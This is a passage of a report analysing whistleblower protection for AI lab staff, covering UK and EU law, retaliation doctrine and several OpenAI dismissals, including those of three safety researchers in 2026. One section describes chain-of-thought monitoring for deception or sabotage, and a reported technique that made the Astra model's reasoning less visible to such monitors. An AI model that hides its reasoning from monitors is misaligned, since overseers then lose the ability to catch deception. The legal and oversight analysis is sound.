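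Some existing bodies might accept part of a report. The Information Commissioner deals with personal data, and Ofcom deals with online safety. The Health and Safety Executive accepts reports of dangers to the public from work activities, and a worker could argue that these include building a dangerous model. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects that the list assigns to other bodies. A worker who reports to a listed body must reasonably believe that the subject falls within that body's responsibilities and that the information is substantially true.

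British law can also protect a disclosure to the press or a nonprofit, under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must be reasonable in going to that recipient. They must also have already told their employer or a prescribed body, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This last condition does not apply if the danger is "exceptionally serious".

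A DeepMind employee in London who called Harris in January 2023 could therefore have had some protection, which no American law offered. The employee would have needed to describe a specific danger, and probably to have told a manager about it. The complaints Harris reports might have been too general to qualify.

### A regulator first, then a newspaper

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model already on sale gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company knows this but has done everything the local law requires. The researcher reports the danger to a public body without telling a manager. After seven months with no action, the researcher tells a newspaper.

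| Legal system | Report to the public body | Report to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| United States, if Grassley's bill passed | Yes, if the researcher reasonably believes that the company failed to respond appropriately | No |
| EU, under the directive alone | No, unless the researcher reasonably believes that there is a breach | No, unless the researcher reasonably believes that there is a breach |
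| Britain | Yes, if the body is a prescribed person for the subject; otherwise only under the stricter conditions | Possibly, under the stricter conditions |

Under Grassley's bill, the dispute would be about the company's response. The company would point out that it had followed every rule, and the researcher would reply that the model was still unsafe. The researcher would still be protected for the earlier report after going to the newspaper, but the company could dismiss the researcher for the newspaper story and say that the report had nothing to do with it.

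In the EU, the researcher could be protected if they reasonably thought that the company had not done enough to reduce a systemic risk, even though the AI Office later found the model compliant. Seven months without action would also be long enough to justify going to the newspaper. But a researcher who knew that the company had broken no rule could not rely on the directive at either stage and would need a broader national law such as Ireland's.

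In Britain, the outcome could depend on which public body the researcher told first. A report to the Health and Safety Executive, if it was the right body, would help to justify going to the newspaper later. A report to the AI Security Institute would not help in the same way. The researcher would then have to show a reasonable fear of retaliation or convince a tribunal that the danger was exceptionally serious, and help with a biological weapon might well qualify. Selling the story would probably end the researcher's legal protection.

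Emailing a manager before making the first report would strengthen the researcher's position in Britain, because the email would count as an earlier disclosure, and under Grassley's bill, because it would give the company something to respond to. It would make less difference under the EU directive. But the company would then know whom to suspect when an official called.

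## Retaliation and how it is proved

Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for raising a concern. They give another reason, such as poor work, a colleague's complaint or a breach of confidentiality rules, and the employee has to prove that the warning played a part. Between April 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI dismissed at least five people who had pressed it on safety or security and who dispute its stated reasons. None of them appears to have sued for retaliation, so no court has tested either side's account.

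### What the employee has to show

A retaliation claim has four parts:

- the employee made a protected disclosure;
- the employer knew about it, or suspected it;
- the employer harmed the employee, for instance by dismissing or demoting them;
- the disclosure helped to cause the harm.

An employee can easily prove that the company knew they had raised a concern if they emailed it to the executive who later dismissed them. This is harder to prove after an anonymous report, because the employee may have to show that the company worked out who made it. A channel that hides identities well therefore makes retaliation less likely but also harder to prove.

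The causal link is usually the hardest part to prove. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, California's general whistleblower law and SB 53, the disclosure only has to be a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision, not the main reason. Employers seldom write such reasons down, so employees mostly rely on indirect evidence. For example, a manager may have praised an employee's work until the employee complained, or the company may have changed its explanation or let colleagues off for the same offence. Since 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation when the punishment comes within 90 days of a protected report of suspected lawbreaking, though the employer can rebut this presumption.

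An employee who proves all four parts can still lose if the employer shows that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. The employer needs "clear and convincing" evidence, whereas the employee only has to show that their case is more likely than not to be true. If a jury thought there was a 60% chance that a lab would have dismissed a researcher anyway, the lab would win under the employee's standard but probably lose under the higher one.

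The employer also has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the complaint, not just that it had the right to. If twenty researchers discuss their work with outsiders on an unapproved app, the company may be entitled to dismiss any of them. But if it dismisses only the one who complained to the board, it will struggle to show that the complaint made no difference.

Grassley's bill would shift the burden to the employer, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. New York's section 740 and the Dodd-Frank Act do not shift it in this way, so an employee who relies on them usually has to prove more.

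### Murray v. UBS

In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to make the contributing-factor test harder to meet. Trevor Murray, who brought the case, had been a research strategist at the bank UBS, where securities rules required him to certify that his reports gave his own independent views. He told his supervisor that people on the trading desk were pressing him to write more favourable reports. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in February 2012, and said it was cutting jobs. A jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

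The Supreme Court held that the employee did not have to prove that his employer bore him ill will. An employer breaks the law if it dismisses someone because of a protected report, whatever its feelings toward them. A lab's managers might like a researcher and think a report was sincere, but it would still be retaliation if they dismissed the researcher only because the report made an investor nervous. The ruling also matters when managers say they have lost trust in an employee, because they may be sincere and still have lost that trust over a protected report.

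*Murray* interprets Sarbanes-Oxley, which generally does not cover private companies such as OpenAI, so the ruling would not directly govern the OpenAI disputes. But California's laws use much the same test. The state's supreme court held in 2022 that an employee need not prove that the employer's stated reason was false. Even if the reason was genuine, the employee can win if the report contributed to the decision and the employer can't show that it would have made the same decision without the report.

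Murray himself has gained little from the ruling. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out his verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors that his report counted as a contributing factor if it "tended to affect" UBS's decision to dismiss him. The court said the report must actually have affected the decision, and ordered a new trial, thirteen years after the dismissal.

### When the disclosure is also the offence

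Dismissals for mishandling information are the hardest to challenge, because the disclosure and the alleged misconduct can be the same act. If a researcher sends test results to an outsider, both sides may agree on what happened and why the company reacted, but disagree about whether the law protected the disclosure.

Whether the law protects an employee who talks to a reporter can depend on whether the employer is a company or the government. In 2007 Boeing dismissed two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. A federal appeals court ruled against them because Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect disclosures to the press. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions during a hijacking alert. The government dismissed him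 for revealing sensitive security information, but the Supreme Court sided with him in 2015. The law for government employees can protect a disclosure to a reporter unless a statute specifically forbids it. That law does not cover an engineer at a private lab, who is in the same position as the Boeing auditors.

An employer can't just call a protected disclosure misconduct, since California requires its reasons for punishing the employee to be "independent" of the disclosure. But it can object to how the disclosure was made, for example if the employee copied far more files than the report needed or used an app that deleted the messages. If the employee both warned the board and sent a document to a friend outside the company, the company can say it welcomed the warning and dismissed the employee for sending the document.

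How the company discovered the breach also matters. Many people who handle secrets every day will eventually break some rule about them. If a company searches only its critics' phones, it will find only the critics' breaches, even if each rule is reasonable. A court would therefore want to know whom else the company investigated and what it did to them.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He was on its superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. Silicon UK relayed a report that, after an internal investigation, the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

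Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said that in 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against theft by foreign spies. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors, and the company formally warned him for it. He had also shown three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety, after checking it for anything sensitive. He said OpenAI identified this document as the leak, but told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

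OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal. It disagreed with his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he already worked at OpenAI. Either one side has the order wrong or they are talking about different incidents.

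If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he has unusually direct evidence that the memo led to his dismissal. OpenAI could hardly prove that it would have dismissed him anyway if one of its own managers had said the memo was the deciding factor. It would be harder for him to show that the memo was a protected disclosure, because in 2024 California protected reports of suspected lawbreaking, and poor security is not always illegal. A similar memo might have a stronger claim to protection today if it reported that OpenAI was ignoring the security commitments in its published framework, since SB 53 made that illegal.

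Izmailov's dismissal could help test OpenAI's explanation. If he sent the directors nothing and was dismissed for a similar leak, that would suggest that OpenAI dismissed leakers whether or not they had complained. The Information's headline, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, suggests another possible motive. Ilya Sutskever had voted to remove Altman five months earlier, and some people may have wanted his allies gone. Dismissing someone for being Sutskever's ally may be unfair, but it isn't retaliation for a protected disclosure.

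The formal warning, any notes from the dismissal meeting, and the brainstorming document would answer most of these questions. Neither side appears to have published them.

### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, lost her job at OpenAI in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The product was a version of ChatGPT that would write erotica for adults. The Wall Street Journal reported her dismissal on 10 February, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. KFGO reported that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

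Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove this was retaliation. The public evidence doesn't prove it, but doesn't rule it out either. Her case would be simpler in one respect than a dispute about mishandled information, because a court could examine the alleged misconduct separately from the warning. It could ask who complained about her, when, and what the investigators found. OpenAI's account would become more plausible if the complaint came before her objection to the launch, and hers would if it came afterwards or if managers had known about it for months and done nothing.

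OpenAI would also have had to take a genuine complaint seriously. The law protects people from retaliation for reporting discrimination too, so a company cannot ignore an accusation just because the accused recently criticised a product.

The timing would help her only if her objection was a protected disclosure, and California does not protect an objection to a lawful product. SB 53 took effect in the month of her dismissal, but harm to children from a chatbot's sexual content would not normally meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. She would probably need to have told a superior that the product was likely to break a law, such as one on sexual material involving minors. She may well have said this when she raised her concerns about child safety. If she did, and OpenAI acted against her within 90 days, California's presumption of retaliation could apply, and OpenAI would have to rebut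 it with evidence about the discrimination charge. The case could therefore depend on the exact words of her objection, which are not public.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. METR published a detailed report in late August. Wang was a programme manager who helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

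They also wanted OpenAI's models to remain easy to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for signs of deception or sabotage. Korbak had been investigating why this monitoring had become less effective for OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise to preserve this kind of monitoring. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a copy of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the three as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

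#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique that reportedly improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. That month OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

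OpenAI suspected the three employees it dismissed of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Greenblatt. Free Press Journal reports that only some of the three had been messaging an outside researcher, in which case the chats cannot explain all three dismissals.

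Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence, because both a leaker and a cautious researcher who is discussing nothing secret have reason to use them. The deleted messages may also have been the best evidence in the researchers' favour. As for the phones, California generally forbids employers to demand employees' personal messages, except those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception.

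The dismissals came more than a week before the 9 October arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room, so the arrest did not prompt them. Free Press Journal incorrectly presents the dismissals as following the arrest.

#### What each side says

OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had parted ways with the researchers. It told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that the investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

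By their own accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to Koch and his co-authors, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

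The three people may have broken different rules, so the differences between OpenAI's reasons do not show that it invented them. But if OpenAI put nothing in writing, a court would have to choose between conflicting memories of the meetings.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight and advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source for The Information and say they had no motive, because the article had undermined their own work on limits across companies. They say that Korbak tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during an unprecedented investigation. They also say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

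Their account of Wang's case is the most specific. The executive had given her access to the email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked OpenAI's IT staff to remove it, but they did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Constantin reports that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders. The letter is more guarded, saying that they do not "believe" they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs and acknowledging that Balesni shared edited materials. Someone would have to compare the original and edited versions to judge whether he had removed everything confidential.

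OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said that the three had broken "clear policies", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say which policies they had broken or how, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. Its claim that the policies were clear contradicts the letter, and dated copies of the policies would show who is right.

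OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little. Publishing evidence of a leak could reveal the secret again, and employers often avoid discussing former staff in public. The researchers' account is easier to check because it is more detailed, but it could still be wrong.

#### Would they have a claim?

The researchers could lose a retaliation case even if everything they say is correct. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts of what OpenAI told them are good evidence that their contacts with outsiders caused the dismissals. But no American whistleblower law that applies to OpenAI protects disclosures to METR or Redwood Research, which are nonprofits, so dismissing Balesni for talking to safety groups would not necessarily have broken those laws.

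They would have a better claim if they could point to warnings they gave inside the company. SB 53 probably covers all three, since they worked on managing serious risks from AI. If one of them told an executive that a model was becoming impossible to monitor, with reasonable cause to think this could lead to a catastrophe, the warning might be protected. That employee would then have to show that whoever decided on the dismissal knew about the warning and that it contributed to the decision.

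In its defense, OpenAI could cite the researchers' statement in the letter that Balesni discussed his work with directors and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. If they did support it, they had less reason to dismiss him for it. A court would need to find out whether that support changed in September, and why.

Wang's claim is harder to assess because the letter doesn't describe a particular warning she gave before her dismissal. But the facts about the email should be easy to check. IT records would show when she asked OpenAI to remove her access, and the executive could confirm how quickly she reported the message. If her account is right and OpenAI had no other complaint, dismissing her looks very harsh, which would be some reason to suspect another motive.

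Koch and his co-authors stress the timing. On 12 September Altman called giving independent evaluators access like an employee's "a great idea", and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord two days before the dismissals. This timing makes the company look inconsistent, but the interval that matters for a retaliation claim is the one between a protected disclosure and the dismissal, and the public accounts give no date for such a disclosure.

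The largest gap in the evidence concerns other employees. Other people at OpenAI presumably talk to outside researchers, some of them on Signal. It isn't public how many phones the security team asked to see, or whether it found similar messages on the phones of people who kept their jobs. An inquiry that checked everyone who knew about the technique would look like an ordinary search for a leak. The researchers would have a much better argument for retaliation if the team started with the people who had campaigned for more openness.

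#### The letter from Congress

In his first letter, on 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. On 2 September, he complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company's reply was open enough.

In a letter sent on 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The members asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

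These are the right questions, but a company does not have to answer a letter from individual members. A committee could subpoena documents. The promise the members asked for is also broader than any existing law, since "safety information" could include a model's design. OpenAI would be unlikely to accept it without limits on what staff could share and with whom.

As of early December, three weeks after the members' deadline, neither OpenAI nor Casar appears to have published a reply, although OpenAI may have answered privately.

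### The effect on colleagues

The researchers say in their letter that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang wrote on X that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Sayidali and colleagues had called the January dismissal a message to everyone still at the company.

These claims are plausible, because people who see a colleague escorted out of the building may well become more careful, but the people making them have an interest in the dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni may have heard from frightened friends, but they do not say how many, and friends of dismissed employees are not typical of the staff. Forlini reports that people inside OpenAI were debating the dismissals, which suggests that the company had not silenced everyone, though employees may discuss a dismissal while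 avoiding the subject that led to it.

According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier before the dismissals. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would be some evidence of fear, although people might also refuse to sign because they disagreed with it or thought the first one had achieved nothing.

The dismissals most obviously discourage employees from contacting outsiders, and OpenAI is entitled to discourage some of that contact to protect its secrets. But employees who can't tell an approved conversation from a forbidden one may avoid both. An engineer who is unsure whether METR may see a file can decide not to send it, and METR will not know what it has missed. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would reduce this problem whether or not the dismissals were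 fair.

The effect on warnings inside the company is harder to predict. If employees believe OpenAI's explanation, they may stop using Signal but continue to raise concerns with managers. If they believe the researchers, they may say less to managers and more to lawyers, officials or journalists. The dismissals would then have encouraged the leaks OpenAI wanted to prevent.

OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports its Integrity Line received in the months before and after 1 October, although a fall could also mean that staff had fewer concerns.
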